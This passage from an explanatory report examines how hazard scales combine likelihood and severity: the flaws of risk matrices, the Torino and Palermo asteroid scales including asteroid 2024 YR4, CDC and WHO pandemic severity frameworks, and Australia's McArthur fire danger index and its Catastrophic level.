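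The matrix ranks the landslide above the flood because the landslide's severity is just above a cut point and the flood's is just below it. Giving extra weight to severe events is often reasonable, but it does not justify this ranking, because the landslide is only slightly more severe and the flood is nearly twice as likely.

Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) gave the standard mathematical analysis of these errors, using three conditions that a sensible matrix should satisfy. Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009) summarises them. Weak consistency requires every risk in the highest level to be quantitatively greater than every risk in the lowest. Betweenness requires that a small change in likelihood or severity does not move a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest. Consistent colouring requires risks of equal size to have the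 same colour as far as possible.

The matrix above satisfies weak consistency because no Low cell contains a product larger than 0.22 (one third times two thirds), the smallest product in any High cell. But weak consistency compares only the top and bottom levels. The landslide is rated High and the flood Medium, so the condition does not rule out their reversal.

The matrix fails betweenness, because a small increase in likelihood and severity can move a hazard from Low to High without passing through Medium. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.33 and a severity of 0.66 is Low. If both numbers rise by 0.01, it becomes High, although their product rises only from 0.22 to 0.23. Designers could prevent this jump by reserving High for the top right cell, but then a hazard with a likelihood and severity of 0.68 (product 0.46) would be High, while one with a likelihood of 0.65 and the greatest possible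 severity (product 0.65) would be Medium.

A separate fault, range compression, gives very different risks the same level. In the matrix above, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.01 and a severity of 0.90 is rated Medium, and the product of the two is 0.009. The flood is also rated Medium, although its product is almost 50 times as large. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

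A matrix can rank hazards less accurately than chance when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more likely hazards tend to be milder. Suppose a two-by-two matrix cuts both quantities at 0.5 and rates a hazard Low if both are below 0.5 and Medium if only one is above. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.70 and a severity of 0.05 is rated Medium, and its expected loss, the product of the two, is 0.035. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is rated Low, but its expected loss is 0.14. Because the product grows as the two quantities get closer, every hazard rated Medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated Low.

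That example is extreme, but negative correlation is common. Eight to Late (2009), which gives a longer account of the proof, points out that many organisations face both frequent minor events and rare serious ones. It is less clear how often matrices lead to bad decisions in practice. Cox noted that little research had rigorously tested whether they improve decisions, so his results show what can go wrong but not how much harm it does. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* recommends abandoning matrices for fully quantitative methods. That is good advice where the numbers exist, but an agency that can't estimate a probability to within a factor of ten will gain little from using that estimate in a calculation.

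### The Torino scale

Astronomers can often estimate an asteroid's collision probability from its orbit and its impact energy from its size and speed. The Torino scale, which a working group of the International Astronomical Union adopted in 1999, combines the two into a whole number from 0 to 10. It works like a risk matrix with irregularly shaped cells. The table condenses NASA's current published wording.

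| Level | Chance of collision | Damage if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Effectively zero, or the object is too small to matter | Rarely any |
| 1 | Extremely unlikely | Not specified |
| 2 | Very unlikely | Not specified |
| 3 | 1% or more | Local |
| 4 | 1% or more | Regional |
| 5 | Serious but uncertain | Regional |
| 6 | Serious but uncertain | Global |
| 7 | Serious but uncertain, with a very close encounter | Global |
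| 8 | Certain | Local |
| 9 | Certain | Regional |
| 10 | Certain | Global |

A higher level does not always indicate a greater expected loss, because the damage rises from local to global between levels 3 and 7, then drops back to local at level 8. A large asteroid with an impact energy of 240,000 megatons of TNT could cause a global catastrophe. If it had an even chance of hitting the Earth, its expected energy would be 120,000 megatons, but its level would be 7 at most. A small asteroid that was certain to hit with 10 megatons would get level 8. Putting collisions that are certain at the top still makes some sense for the public, since people near the impact site would have to leave.

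Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, listed several features of the Torino scale that are awkward for specialists. The scale ignores how soon an impact would happen, so one 90 days away gets the same number as one 90 years away. It gives 0 to every impact below one megaton, however probable. Because it uses whole numbers, two nearly identical cases can get different numbers. Those numbers can differ by more than one, since neighbouring regions of the chart are not always numbered consecutively. They also wrote that these simplifications make the scale better for communicating with the public, which is its intended purpose.

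The Torino scale originally described levels 2 to 4 as "meriting concern", and Richard Binzel, the MIT professor who created the scale, acknowledged complaints that it frightened people. In 2005, MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* reported a new wording, which astronomers had first published the previous autumn. Levels 2 to 4 now merit "attention by astronomers", and the descriptions add that further observations will very probably bring the level down to 0. The calculations that assign an asteroid to a level did not change.

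The new wording brought back the time to impact, but only in the advice attached to the level. At levels 3 and 4, the public need pay attention only if the encounter is less than a decade away. In December 2004, the asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest any asteroid has reached, for a possible impact in 2029. Oddly, under the revised wording this did not merit public attention, although a level 3 asteroid that might hit in eight years would.

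### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Twenty years later, on 27 December 2024, a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid of that kind, 2024 YR4. Monitoring centres soon calculated that it could hit the Earth on 22 December 2032. It rose to level 1 in the last days of the year, according to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026). This was unusual but not alarming, since a few asteroids reach level 1 every year.

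On 27 January 2025 the estimated probability passed 1%, and the asteroid went to level 3. Two days later the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), a worldwide collaboration of observers and analysts, issued its first official notification of a potential impact. The network's own rule for warnings requires a probability above 1% and a diameter above roughly 10 m.

The probability kept rising until it reached 3.1% on 18 February. By 23 February it had fallen to 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, according to IAWN's *Final Notification* (2025). The level fell from 3 to 1 and then to 0. It skipped level 2 because the regions for levels 3 and 1 border each other at that size of asteroid.

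The estimated chance of a collision rose and fell because new observations narrowed down where the asteroid might be, not because the asteroid became more and then less dangerous. Early observations leave a long strip of space in which an asteroid might be on the date in question. If the strip is 100 Earth widths long, the Earth lies inside it and every position is equally likely, the chance of a collision is 1%. Better observations might shrink the strip to 32 Earth widths. If the Earth is still inside, the chance rises to about 3%, although astronomers have found nothing that points specifically to a collision. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost zero. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes this pattern as well understood.

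Astronomers had expected the drop in this case. In slides from early February, IAWN (2025) showed that the impact probability would probably fall below 0.1%, though in the worst case it could climb above 20%. Level 3 covers every probability from 1% up to near certainty for an asteroid that would cause only local destruction, so a rise from 1.2% to 20% would have left the level unchanged. The level changed because the probability did, while the estimated width stayed at roughly 40 to 90 m, but someone who saw only the level could not have known which of the two had changed.

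The scale also covers only collisions with the Earth. After the risk to the Earth had gone, asteroid 2024 YR4 still had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon, which might have thrown debris towards the Earth. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon* reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out an impact on the Moon.

### The Palermo scale

For specialists, Chesley and colleagues proposed the Palermo scale, which compares an asteroid with the background risk from all other impacts:

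Palermo value = log₁₀ [P ÷ (f × T)]

f = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

P is the probability of the impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. The term f is the average yearly frequency of impacts with at least that much energy. A value of 0 means the asteroid is as threatening as the background over the same period, −2 means a hundredth as threatening, and +1 means ten times as threatening.

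Substituting the second formula into the first turns the fraction into P × E^0.8 ÷ (0.03 × T). The Palermo value therefore depends roughly on the product of probability and energy, divided by the time available. This hides differences between impacts, since one with a tenth of the probability and 18 times the energy gets the same value. But the scale has no cut points, so a small change in the orbit cannot cause a large jump in the value.

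The formula shows how much information level 3 left out. The Palermo values in the next table assume an energy of 8 megatons for 2024 YR4, which is roughly right for a stony asteroid 55 m wide.

| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact | Torino level | Approximate Palermo value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 | −0.6 |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | −0.2 |
| 20 February | 0.28% | 1 | −1.2 |
| 23 February | 0.004% | 0 | −3.1 |

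Even at its peak, the asteroid was a little less threatening than the background. It had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, while the chance that some asteroid of at least the same energy would hit over those eight years was about 4.5%. If this asteroid's chance had been 20%, its value would have been about +0.7, clearly above the background, but its Torino level would still have been 3. According to Asteroid Day's *Asteroids and the Formation of the Solar System*, Apophis reached 1.10 in 2004, which is about 13 times the background.

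Dividing an asteroid's risk by the background risk puts it in perspective, but does not measure what people could do about it. Eight years' notice of a possible impact is useful because it gives people time to plan a deflection or evacuation, which they cannot do for an asteroid nobody has found. The comparison with background risk therefore does not show that the attention to 2024 YR4 was excessive.

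Including the time to impact matters more for events far in the future. Chesley and colleagues used the asteroid Eros as an extreme test. It has perhaps a one in a million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. Because Eros is so large, its expected energy is 160 megatons, far more than for any of the 23 objects in their table, but its Palermo value is only −3.9. Ranking by expected energy alone would have put Eros at the top of a list of dangers to deal with now.

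### Scales that keep the parts visible

Another solution is to publish the parts along with the level, as the UK Met Office does for weather warnings. Its forecasters place an expected event on a matrix of likelihood and impact, and the cell determines whether the warning is yellow, amber or red. The public can see the matrix with a tick in the chosen cell. A yellow warning may mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely, and the tick shows which. A commuter might ignore flooding that would only delay a train, but move a car if the same colour meant a small chance of deep water.

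The matrix's mathematical faults remain even when it is published. Taggart and Wilke, of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, compare two forecasts to show how a matrix of this type can go wrong if it treats moderate, severe and extreme weather as separate outcomes. In their example, an outcome with a probability below 10% gets no warning.

- Forecast A gives a 9% chance of moderate weather, 9% of severe weather and 9% of extreme weather. No single outcome reaches 10%, so there is no warning.
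- Forecast B gives an 11% chance of moderate weather and no chance of anything worse. This produces a yellow warning.

Forecast A is much more threatening than Forecast B because its chance of at least moderate weather is 27%, compared with 11%. The forecaster issues no warning for Forecast A only because the matrix divides the danger among three columns.

The remedy is to define the columns as "moderate or worse", "severe or worse" and "extreme". The forecaster then selects one cell in each column and issues the highest warning among them. In an example for heavy rain in Sydney, the three thresholds are 100, 150 and 200 mm in 24 hours, and the probability cut points are 10%, 40% and 70%. Taggart and Wilke also require that the warning level never fall as likelihood or severity rises. Their method combines a lookup table with the maximum rule. It prevents the reversal between Forecasts A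 and B, but the warning level still depends on the cut points.

The published Met Office matrix also assigns yellow to some cells in its lowest likelihood row. Taken literally, this would mean a permanent yellow warning, because there is always a tiny chance of severe weather. Taggart and Wilke acknowledge that the Met Office does not do this in practice, because its forecasters require a minimum likelihood above zero before they issue a warning. They also believe its actual methods may be closer to their own than the matrix suggests. A harder problem to fix is that agencies usually describe impact in words, so two forecasters with identical estimates can choose different cells.

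CDC's newer influenza framework keeps two quantities separate, whereas the US Geological Survey publishes separate volcano ratings for aviation (Green, Yellow, Orange or Red) and for people on the ground (Normal, Advisory, Watch or Warning). The two ratings usually rise and fall together, but they can differ when an eruption threatens one group more than the other. In early May 2018, lava from Kīlauea in Hawaii was destroying houses, but the volcano was producing relatively little ash. The ground rating was Warning, the highest, while the aviation code was Orange. The observatory raised the aviation code to Red on 15 May, when ash emissions from the summit increased. With a single scale, it would have had to give pilots the highest alert too early or give homeowners a lower one than they needed.

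Each volcano code still combines likelihood and severity, but for a group of people who face much the same decision. Pilots can fly around an ash cloud, while a family in the path of a lava flow has to leave home.

### When one number is enough

A single number is easy to remember and quick to use. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices on similar grounds, saying that they produce timely results in a workshop, direct decision-makers to the highest priorities and start discussions that can be more useful than the rating itself. Public warnings don't offer that last benefit, because most recipients had no part in the discussion.

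The case for a single number is strongest when everyone faces the same choice. Suppose that a precaution costs C and completely prevents a loss L, which would otherwise occur with probability p. On average the precaution is worth taking when

p × L > C

If C and L are the same for everyone, an agency can compare the expected loss, pL, with the cost, C, and issue one instruction. Nobody needs to know p and L separately, because only their product affects the decision. A siren used to send everyone in a small valley walking uphill comes close to this case.

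The argument for a single number weakens when users' costs and losses differ. Moving a car away from a river might cost £20 in time and fuel and save £10,000, so the owner should move it if the chance of flooding exceeds 0.2%. Evacuating a hospital might cost £500,000 and prevent a loss of £5 million, so the managers should wait until the chance exceeds 10%. At a 2% chance, only the owner should act. A single alert level can't be right for both, but with a published probability each could apply their own threshold.

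A single number also fails when different precautions reduce different parts of the risk. A vaccine reduces the number of people who fall ill, while more intensive care beds reduce the share of patients who die. A health service that knows only the expected number of deaths cannot tell which to buy first.

Two-part warnings also have a drawback, since people have to read and understand both parts. There is little evidence on whether the public makes better decisions with two parts than with one, and the Met Office's own record is not enough to settle the question. Taggart and Wilke report that the Met Office's impact-based warnings undergo some subjective checking after the event but no objective verification.

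## From one axis to two in the US pandemic severity scales

In February 2007, CDC introduced the Pandemic Severity Index, which had five categories and measured only severity. WHO's pandemic phases did not measure severity, and in 2009 WHO declared its top phase for a mostly mild virus. CDC later replaced its index with a framework that scores transmissibility and severity separately.

### The Pandemic Severity Index

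CDC modelled the index on hurricane categories. Julie Gerberding, then CDC's director, said that after Hurricane Katrina people already had different levels of severity in their minds, according to CIDRAP News' *HHS ties pandemic mitigation advice to severity* (2007). Officials put the 1957 and 1968 pandemics in Category 2 and the 1918 pandemic in Category 5.

The category depended on the case-fatality ratio, which CDC's *Interim Pre-pandemic Planning Guidance* (2007) defined as the share of clinically ill people who die. CDC's press release, *HHS Unveils Two Efforts to Advance Pandemic Flu Preparedness* (2007), instead used the share of infected people who die. If half of infections cause no symptoms, a pandemic that kills 2% of the ill kills only 1% of the infected, which would make it Category 4 instead of Category 5.

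CDC converted the ratio into a number of deaths by assuming that 30% of the population would fall ill and that nobody would take measures against the virus. In a country of 300 million, that is 90 million people, so a ratio of 0.1% gives 90,000 deaths and a ratio of 2% gives 1.8 million.

| Category | Case-fatality ratio | Implied deaths among 300 million people | School dismissal to plan for | Other main advice |
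|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.1% | Under 90,000 | None | Ill people stay at home |
| 2 | 0.1–0.5% | 90,000–450,000 | Up to 4 weeks, if local officials think it justified | Ill people stay at home; other measures optional |
| 3 | 0.5–1% | 450,000–900,000 | As for Category 2 | As for Category 2 |
| 4 | 1–2% | 900,000–1.8 million | Up to 12 weeks | Ill people and their households stay at home; adults reduce contacts at work and in public |
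| 5 | 2% or more | 1.8 million or more | As for Category 4 | As for Category 4 |

The index had five categories but only three sets of advice, a milder case of the fault that reviewers later found in WHO's phases.

CDC separated the strength of the response from its timing. The category determined which measures a state should use. The signal to start them was a laboratory-confirmed cluster in that state or region, with linked cases in more than one household. A Category 5 pandemic on another continent would therefore put officials on alert but would not trigger school closures in Ohio.

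CDC gave two reasons for using the fatality ratio as the only criterion. Investigators might be able to estimate it from the first small outbreaks, before most other figures were available. The ratio also varies far more between pandemics than the share of people who fall ill, so it has a greater effect on the number of deaths.

### Why the index failed in 2009

The fatality ratio turned out to be one of the hardest figures to estimate early in a pandemic. Suppose a new virus makes 1,000 people ill and kills two of them, a ratio of 0.2%. If doctors find only the 100 sickest patients, including both who die, the apparent ratio is 2%, and the pandemic is rated Category 5 instead of Category 2. The delay between illness and death lowers the apparent ratio. If one of the two patients who eventually die is still alive when officials do the calculation, the apparent ratio is 1%.

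In 2009 the missing mild cases mattered more. Reed, Biggerstaff and colleagues (2013) pointed out in *Novel Framework for Assessing Epidemiologic Effects of Influenza Epidemics and Pandemics* that confirmed US cases in the first few weeks gave a crude case-fatality ratio of 0.3%, about ten times the later estimate. At the illness rate the index assumed, a ratio of 0.3% implies 270,000 deaths among 300 million people, while the actual US toll was about 12,500.

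The category also depended on which country's cases officials counted. Mexico's crude case fatality ratio of 2.2% in mid-May put the virus in Category 5, with schools closed for up to 12 weeks, while the US ratio of just under 0.1% put it in Category 1, with no closures.

Even a perfect fatality ratio would not have fully captured a pandemic's severity, because CDC assumed a fixed illness rate. The next table compares three invented viruses in a population of 300 million.

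| Virus | Share who fall ill | Case-fatality ratio | People ill | Deaths | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.4% | 30 million | 120,000 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 0.4% | 90 million | 360,000 | 2 |
| C | 10% | 0.6% | 30 million | 180,000 | 3 |

Viruses A and B are in the same category, although B causes three times as many deaths. Virus C is in a higher category than B but causes half as many deaths.

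CDC was still right that the number of deaths usually depends more on the fatality ratio than on how many people fall ill. On the scales that Reed and colleagues later drew up from past seasons and pandemics, the share of a community that falls ill runs from under 10% to over 25%, while the fatality ratio runs from under 0.02% to over 1%. But illness is a burden too, and virus B would keep 60 million more people at home sick than virus A, many of whom would need a doctor. A single national fatality ratio also hides large differences between age groups.

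### The coarse early assessment

Reed and colleagues, all at CDC, searched the literature on influenza since 1918 for measures that officials could obtain early and that varied enough between outbreaks to be useful. They then built two versions of a two-axis framework, one for the first weeks of a pandemic and a more detailed one for later.

The early version, the initial assessment, has only two grades on each axis, "low-moderate" and "moderate-high". Transmissibility has eight indicators. It counts as moderate-high if, for example, more than 20% of a patient's household contacts fall ill, or if each case infects at least 1.8 others on average. Severity has five indicators, with cut points of 1% for the case-fatality ratio, 10% for the share of cases admitted to hospital and 10 deaths per 100 hospitalisations. Some indicators, such as genetic markers in the virus and experiments on animals,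 need few or no human cases.

Reed and colleagues set the 1% cut point for the fatality ratio ten times higher than the one in the later assessment because the early US ratio in 2009 had been about ten times too high. That would have put the early US figure of 0.3% in the lower grade. Mexico's 2.2% would still have been in the upper grade, so the higher cut point helps only where officials miss mild cases at roughly the US rate.

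The two grades on each axis produce four profiles:

| | Low-moderate severity | Moderate-high severity |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate-high transmissibility** | B: reduce transmission and prepare for absences from school and work | D: treat all ill people early and reduce spread |
| **Low-moderate transmissibility** | A: similar to ordinary seasonal influenza | C: treat all ill people early and reduce spread |

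Profiles B and C can both cause more deaths than a normal season, but for different reasons. The framework shows this difference by scoring each axis separately, and multiplying the two scores into one number would hide it.

### The refined assessment

Once better data are available, officials score transmissibility from 1 to 5 and severity from 1 to 7. The next two tables, one for each axis, give the main cut points. The published ranges leave small gaps between some scores.

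| Transmissibility score | Share of community who fall ill, % | Share of household contacts who fall ill, % | Basic reproductive number | Peak share of outpatient visits for influenza-like illness, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <10 | <5 | <1.1 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 11–15 | 6–10 | 1.2–1.3 | 4–6 |
| 3 | 16–20 | 11–15 | 1.4–1.5 | 7–9 |
| 4 | 21–24 | 16–20 | 1.6–1.7 | 10–12 |
| 5 | >25 | >21 | >1.8 | >13 |

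| Severity score | Case-fatality ratio, % | Share of cases admitted to hospital, % | Deaths per 100 hospitalisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | <0.02 | <0.5 | <3 |
| 2 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.5–0.8 | 4–6 |
| 3 | 0.05–0.1 | 0.8–1.5 | 7–9 |
| 4 | 0.1–0.25 | 1.5–3 | 10–12 |
| 5 | 0.25–0.5 | 3–5 | 13–15 |
| 6 | 0.5–1 | 5–7 | 16–18 |
| 7 | >1 | >7 | >18 |

The overall score on each axis is the median of the available indicators, so one wild figure has little effect.

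The new severity scale has more levels for mild viruses than the old index and fewer for deadly ones. It divides Category 1, which covered every fatality ratio below 0.1%, into scores 1, 2 and 3, and merges Categories 4 and 5 into score 7. Because score 7 has no upper limit, a virus that killed 1.5% of its patients would get the same score as one that killed 50%. This is a sensible trade-off for influenza, since most pandemics and all ordinary seasons are towards the mild end, but the lost detail would matter in a pandemic worse than that of 1918.

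Officials then plot the two scores on a chart beside past outbreaks. The 1918 pandemic, which was highly transmissible and very severe, is in the upper right corner. Three ordinary influenza seasons are at the lower left. The pandemics of 1957, 1968 and 2009 cluster in the upper centre because they spread more readily than seasonal influenza but were at most moderately more severe than some recent seasons. The background colour shows the product of transmissibility and severity as expected deaths in the US population, from blue for few to red for many.

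### Scoring the 2009 influenza

The 2009 virus scores 3 for transmissibility and 2 for severity. Every indicator in the paper has the same score as the others on its axis:

| Indicator | Printed value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Share of household contacts who fell ill | 13% | 3 |
| Share of community who fell ill | 20% | 3 |
| Peak share of outpatient visits | 7% | 3 |
| Basic reproductive number | 1.4 | 3 |
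| Case-fatality ratio | 0.02% | 2 |
| Share of cases admitted to hospital | 0.05% | 2 |
| Deaths per 100 hospitalisations | 4.7 | 2 |

The hospital figure can't be right. The three severity measures are linked by definition:

deaths ÷ cases = (hospitalisations ÷ cases) × (deaths ÷ hospitalisations)

With the printed values, the right-hand side is 0.05% × 0.047, or about 0.002%, roughly an eighth of the printed fatality ratio. Dividing that fatality ratio, 0.02%, by 0.047 gives a hospitalisation ratio of about 0.4%. The printed 0.05% is therefore probably a slip for 0.5%, which would give a fatality ratio of 0.024%. A ratio of 0.5% also fits a score of 2, whereas 0.05% would score only 1.

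The slip does not change the result, because the median of 2, 1 and 2 is still 2. But the result is less secure than three matching scores would make it seem. Any two of the severity measures determine the third, so the table contains only two independent pieces of evidence. A fatality ratio of 0.02% and a hospitalisation ratio of 0.5% are also the lowest values that score 2, so if both were slightly lower, the virus would score 1.

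The overall score also combines age groups that differed sharply. Among people under 18, 26% fell ill but only 0.005% of those died, which gives 5 for transmissibility and 1 for severity. Among people over 65, 15% fell ill and 0.18% of those died, which gives 2 for transmissibility and 4 for severity. A headteacher or the manager of a nursing home would therefore have learned little from the national score about the danger to the people in their care.

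### Scoring COVID-19

The framework was only for influenza, but governments had few plans for a coronavirus pandemic in early 2020, so they turned to their influenza plans. *Assessing the severity of COVID-19* (Freitas, Napimoga and Donalisio, 2020) applied the refined scales to early figures, most of them from China.

About 22% of household contacts fell ill, and estimates of the reproductive number were between 2.0 and 2.5, so every transmissibility indicator scored 5. The severity scores varied widely, from 4, which starts at a fatality ratio of 0.1%, to 7, which starts at 1%. If a quarter of 300 million people fell ill, those ratios would mean 75,000 and 750,000 deaths.

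The range looks wider than the evidence justifies. Fourteen of the 21 severity scores are 7, so the median is 7, the same as for 1918. One of the two 4s comes from a single hospital in Wuhan, where 6 of 53 patients with a known outcome had died. The 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 2.8% to 19.9%, which covers every score from 1 to 7. The other 4 comes from Chinese health workers, with two deaths among 1,036 cases. We can't infer much about the general population from either group.

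A median of 7 can also be misleading, because Freitas and colleagues scored early data on scales that don't adjust for missed mild cases. Their national figures for China total 1,023 deaths among 44,672 confirmed cases, or 2.3%. If officials had missed mild cases at the rate seen in the United States in 2009, the true ratio of deaths to cases would have been about 0.23%, which scores 4. Nobody knew in March 2020 whether that correction applied to a different virus. Some patients were also still in hospital, which made the ratio too low.

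With such poor data, the coarse assessment's two severity grades were more useful than the refined assessment's seven and would have avoided most of this difficulty. The national fatality ratio was above 1%, about 19% of cases were severe or critical, and both transmissibility indicators were above their cut points. COVID-19 was therefore in profile D, the most serious of the four, whichever refined severity score was right.

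Prevent Epidemics (2020) also plotted COVID-19 on the framework by age group, with data up to 9 March. It projected a severe pandemic for people over 60 and possibly a mild one for children, and judged it too early to say for healthy adults between 20 and 60. The age breakdown was more informative than a single range from 4 to 7, because part of the variation was a real difference between people rather than measurement error.

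### From score to action

CDC formally adopted the two-axis framework as the Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework in 2014. *Updated Preparedness and Response Framework for Influenza Pandemics*, by Holloway, Rasmussen and colleagues, replaced the index with the severity framework and fitted it into a sequence of six intervals, from investigating the first cases to preparing for another wave. Officials would normally make their first assessment once the virus was spreading efficiently between people, then update it. CDC also replaced the index with the framework in its 2017 guidelines on measures such as school closures.

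The 2014 guidance loosened the link between score and action. Under the index, a school district could look up the category and see how many weeks of closure to plan for. In the 2014 guidance, early advice such as staying at home when ill applies whatever the score, and officials use the assessment to help decide whether to add disruptive measures, including school dismissals and quarantine. CDC wrote that the guidance was not meant to be prescriptive, and that officials should also consider local conditions and the availability of treatment.

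Dropping the strict rule was reasonable after 2009, because under such a rule a tenfold error in the fatality ratio could have led directly to school closures. But the change also lost some of the benefit of agreeing on thresholds in advance. A mayor who learned in March 2020 that severity was between 4 and 7 still had to decide how long to close the schools, without an agreed answer.

There is little evidence that the framework guided US decisions in 2020. The two published assessments described above came from outside CDC, and neither shows that any government chose a measure because of a score. Officials may have used the framework internally, but a scale meant to coordinate federal, state and local action needs a score that everyone can see.

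CDC has not withdrawn the framework. Its web page *Pandemic Severity Assessment Framework (PSAF)* still describes it as a guide for deciding which actions to recommend, though only for new influenza A viruses.

### WHO's three indicators and Singapore's trial

WHO also responded to the 2009 pandemic by splitting severity into separate indicators. Its Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment (PISA) uses the same three as its pandemic guidance: transmissibility, seriousness of disease, and impact on health care. CDC's two axes measure the third only indirectly, since the same number of patients can fill one country's hospitals and leave beds free in another's.

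Singapore's health ministry tried PISA with weekly data from eight hospitals, 50 clinics and the national laboratory. *Implementing the World Health Organization Pandemic Influenza Severity Assessment framework* (Pung and Lee, 2020) describes the results. WHO had not documented how to combine several measurements into one indicator, so Pung and Lee devised their own rule. For transmissibility and seriousness, they ranked each week's measurements against those from the previous two years and averaged the ranks. An average below the 70th percentile was low, from the 70th to the 90th moderate, and above the 90th high.

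This method is simple and works for measurements in different units, but it compares current influenza only with recent influenza. If every measurement exceeded its two-year maximum, the average would be 100, whether the cause was a bad season or a repeat of 1918. Singapore's percentiles are better than CDC's fixed cut points for detecting an unusual week, but worse for comparing pandemics.

For impact, Pung and Lee counted the patients with confirmed influenza who entered intensive care or died each week. They tested two cut points for a moderate alert, three and four patients, and kept the high alert at six:

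| Result, 2011–2017 | Moderate alert at 3 | Moderate alert at 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate alerts | 29 | 20 |
| Moderate alerts followed by sustained moderate activity | 9 (31%) | 3 (15%) |
| Quiet weeks without an alert | 81% | 88% |
| Sustained high periods with a moderate alert beforehand | 4 of 4 | All |

They chose four, which produced fewer alerts in quiet weeks and still gave warning before every sustained high period. However, 17 of the 20 moderate alerts were not followed by sustained moderate activity, and four high periods are too few to show that the warning is reliable.

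In the weekly reports for early 2018, the sixth week had high transmissibility, low seriousness and high impact, a pattern that a single level would have hidden. But the impact level changed seven times in ten weeks. The country had only 5.6 million people, so patient numbers were small and a difference of two patients could move the level across a cut point. A step-down rule that waited for two or three quieter weeks would have prevented many of these changes.

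WHO published its guide to PISA in 2017. Singapore's experience shows that a well-equipped health ministry can assess all three indicators every week. It also shows that one country's "high" may not match another's, because each country chooses its own measurements and may have to invent its own rule for combining them.

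## Australia's fire danger ratings and the index behind them

Australian fire agencies already had a rule for combining measurements into a level, whereas Singapore's health ministry had to devise its own. The Australian rule was a formula from the 1960s that turned four measurements of weather and dryness into one index. After the country's deadliest bushfires, in 2009, the agencies added a level at the top without changing the formula. In 2022 they replaced the formula, the levels and the advice together.

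### McArthur's index

Alan McArthur, a forester who studied fire behaviour, based his first ratings on how hard fires were to put out. *Introduction to the Australian Fire Danger Rating System* (Hollis, Matthews and Fox-Hughes) reports that his 1958 tables drew on 89 experimental fires and used six grades, from fires that would not spread to fires extremely difficult to suppress. He later turned the grades into classes of fire danger on a scale from 1 to 100, and based the classes on weather and drought alone so that forecasters could predict them.

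Foresters first read the Forest Fire Danger Index (FFDI) off a slide rule. In 1980 Noble, Gill and Bary published an equation that fits it:

FFDI = 2 × exp(−0.45 + 0.987 × ln D − 0.0345 × H + 0.0338 × T + 0.0234 × V)

T is the air temperature in °C, H is the relative humidity in per cent, and V is the wind speed in km/h. D is the drought factor, a number up to 10 that estimates how much of the fine fuel on the forest floor is dry enough to burn. The original classes were Low (below 5), Moderate (5–12), High (12–24), Very High (24–50) and Extreme (50 and above).

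Take a day of 40 °C with 10% humidity, a 50 km/h wind and a drought factor of 10. The expression in brackets is −0.45 + 2.273 − 0.345 + 1.352 + 1.170 = 4.000, and 2 × exp(4.000) is about 109. Because the weather is in an exponent, each change in it multiplies the index:

| Change to the example day | FFDI |
|---|---|
| None | 109 |
| 35 °C instead of 40 °C | 92 |
| Wind of 40 km/h instead of 50 km/h | 86 |
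| Humidity of 20% instead of 10% | 77 |
| Drought factor of 5 instead of 10 | 55 |

McArthur meant 100 to represent a hypothetical worst summer day, with a temperature of 35 °C, 10% humidity, a 45 km/h wind and average summer drought. In the 1980 equation, those conditions score about 82 rather than 100, even with the highest drought factor, probably because McArthur revised his slide rules several times. Australia has had hotter and windier days than the one he chose as the limit.

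### Black Saturday and the Catastrophic level

On 7 February 2009, bushfires in Victoria killed 173 people and burned more than 450,000 hectares. Melbourne reached 46.4 °C. At 46 °C and 5% humidity, close to the conditions in parts of the state, the example day would have had an index of about 159. Under the original cut points, it would have been rated Extreme, the same as a day that scored 55.

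Victoria set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, which recommended a revision of the fire danger ratings. A national taskforce made the change in 2009. It added a level above Extreme, which most states called Catastrophic and Victoria called Code Red, and moved the existing levels to higher index values. For forest, the cut points changed as follows:

| FFDI | Before the change | After the change |
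|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Low | Low–Moderate |
| 5–12 | Moderate | Low–Moderate |
| 12–24 | High | High |
| 24–50 | Very High | Very High |
| 50–75 | Extreme | Severe |
| 75–100 | Extreme | Extreme |
| 100 and above | Extreme | Catastrophic or Code Red |

The taskforce left the formula unchanged. A day that scored 60 was now rated Severe instead of Extreme, although its weather was just as dangerous.

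The new level was also open-ended, like Category 5 for hurricanes, so days that scored 101 and 159 still had the same rating. This matters less than it did under the old cut points, because agencies advise people to leave fire-prone areas on any Catastrophic day and have no stronger advice to give for higher scores.

### What the new level left unrepaired

McArthur had produced only two indices, one for forest and one for grassland, so forecasters had to treat shrubland and desert vegetation as one or the other. The two indices were directly relevant to only a third of Australia's vegetation types, according to Kington's *Social Research Summary*, a report for the project that replaced them.

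The states continued to rate and display fire danger differently. Western Australia had developed separate ratings for its jarrah and karri forests, and states differed in how they accounted for the amount of grass. Victoria's roadside sign had a gap before Code Red. More than half of the people who later discussed the sign in focus groups thought the gap meant they didn't need to do anything until the arrow crossed it.

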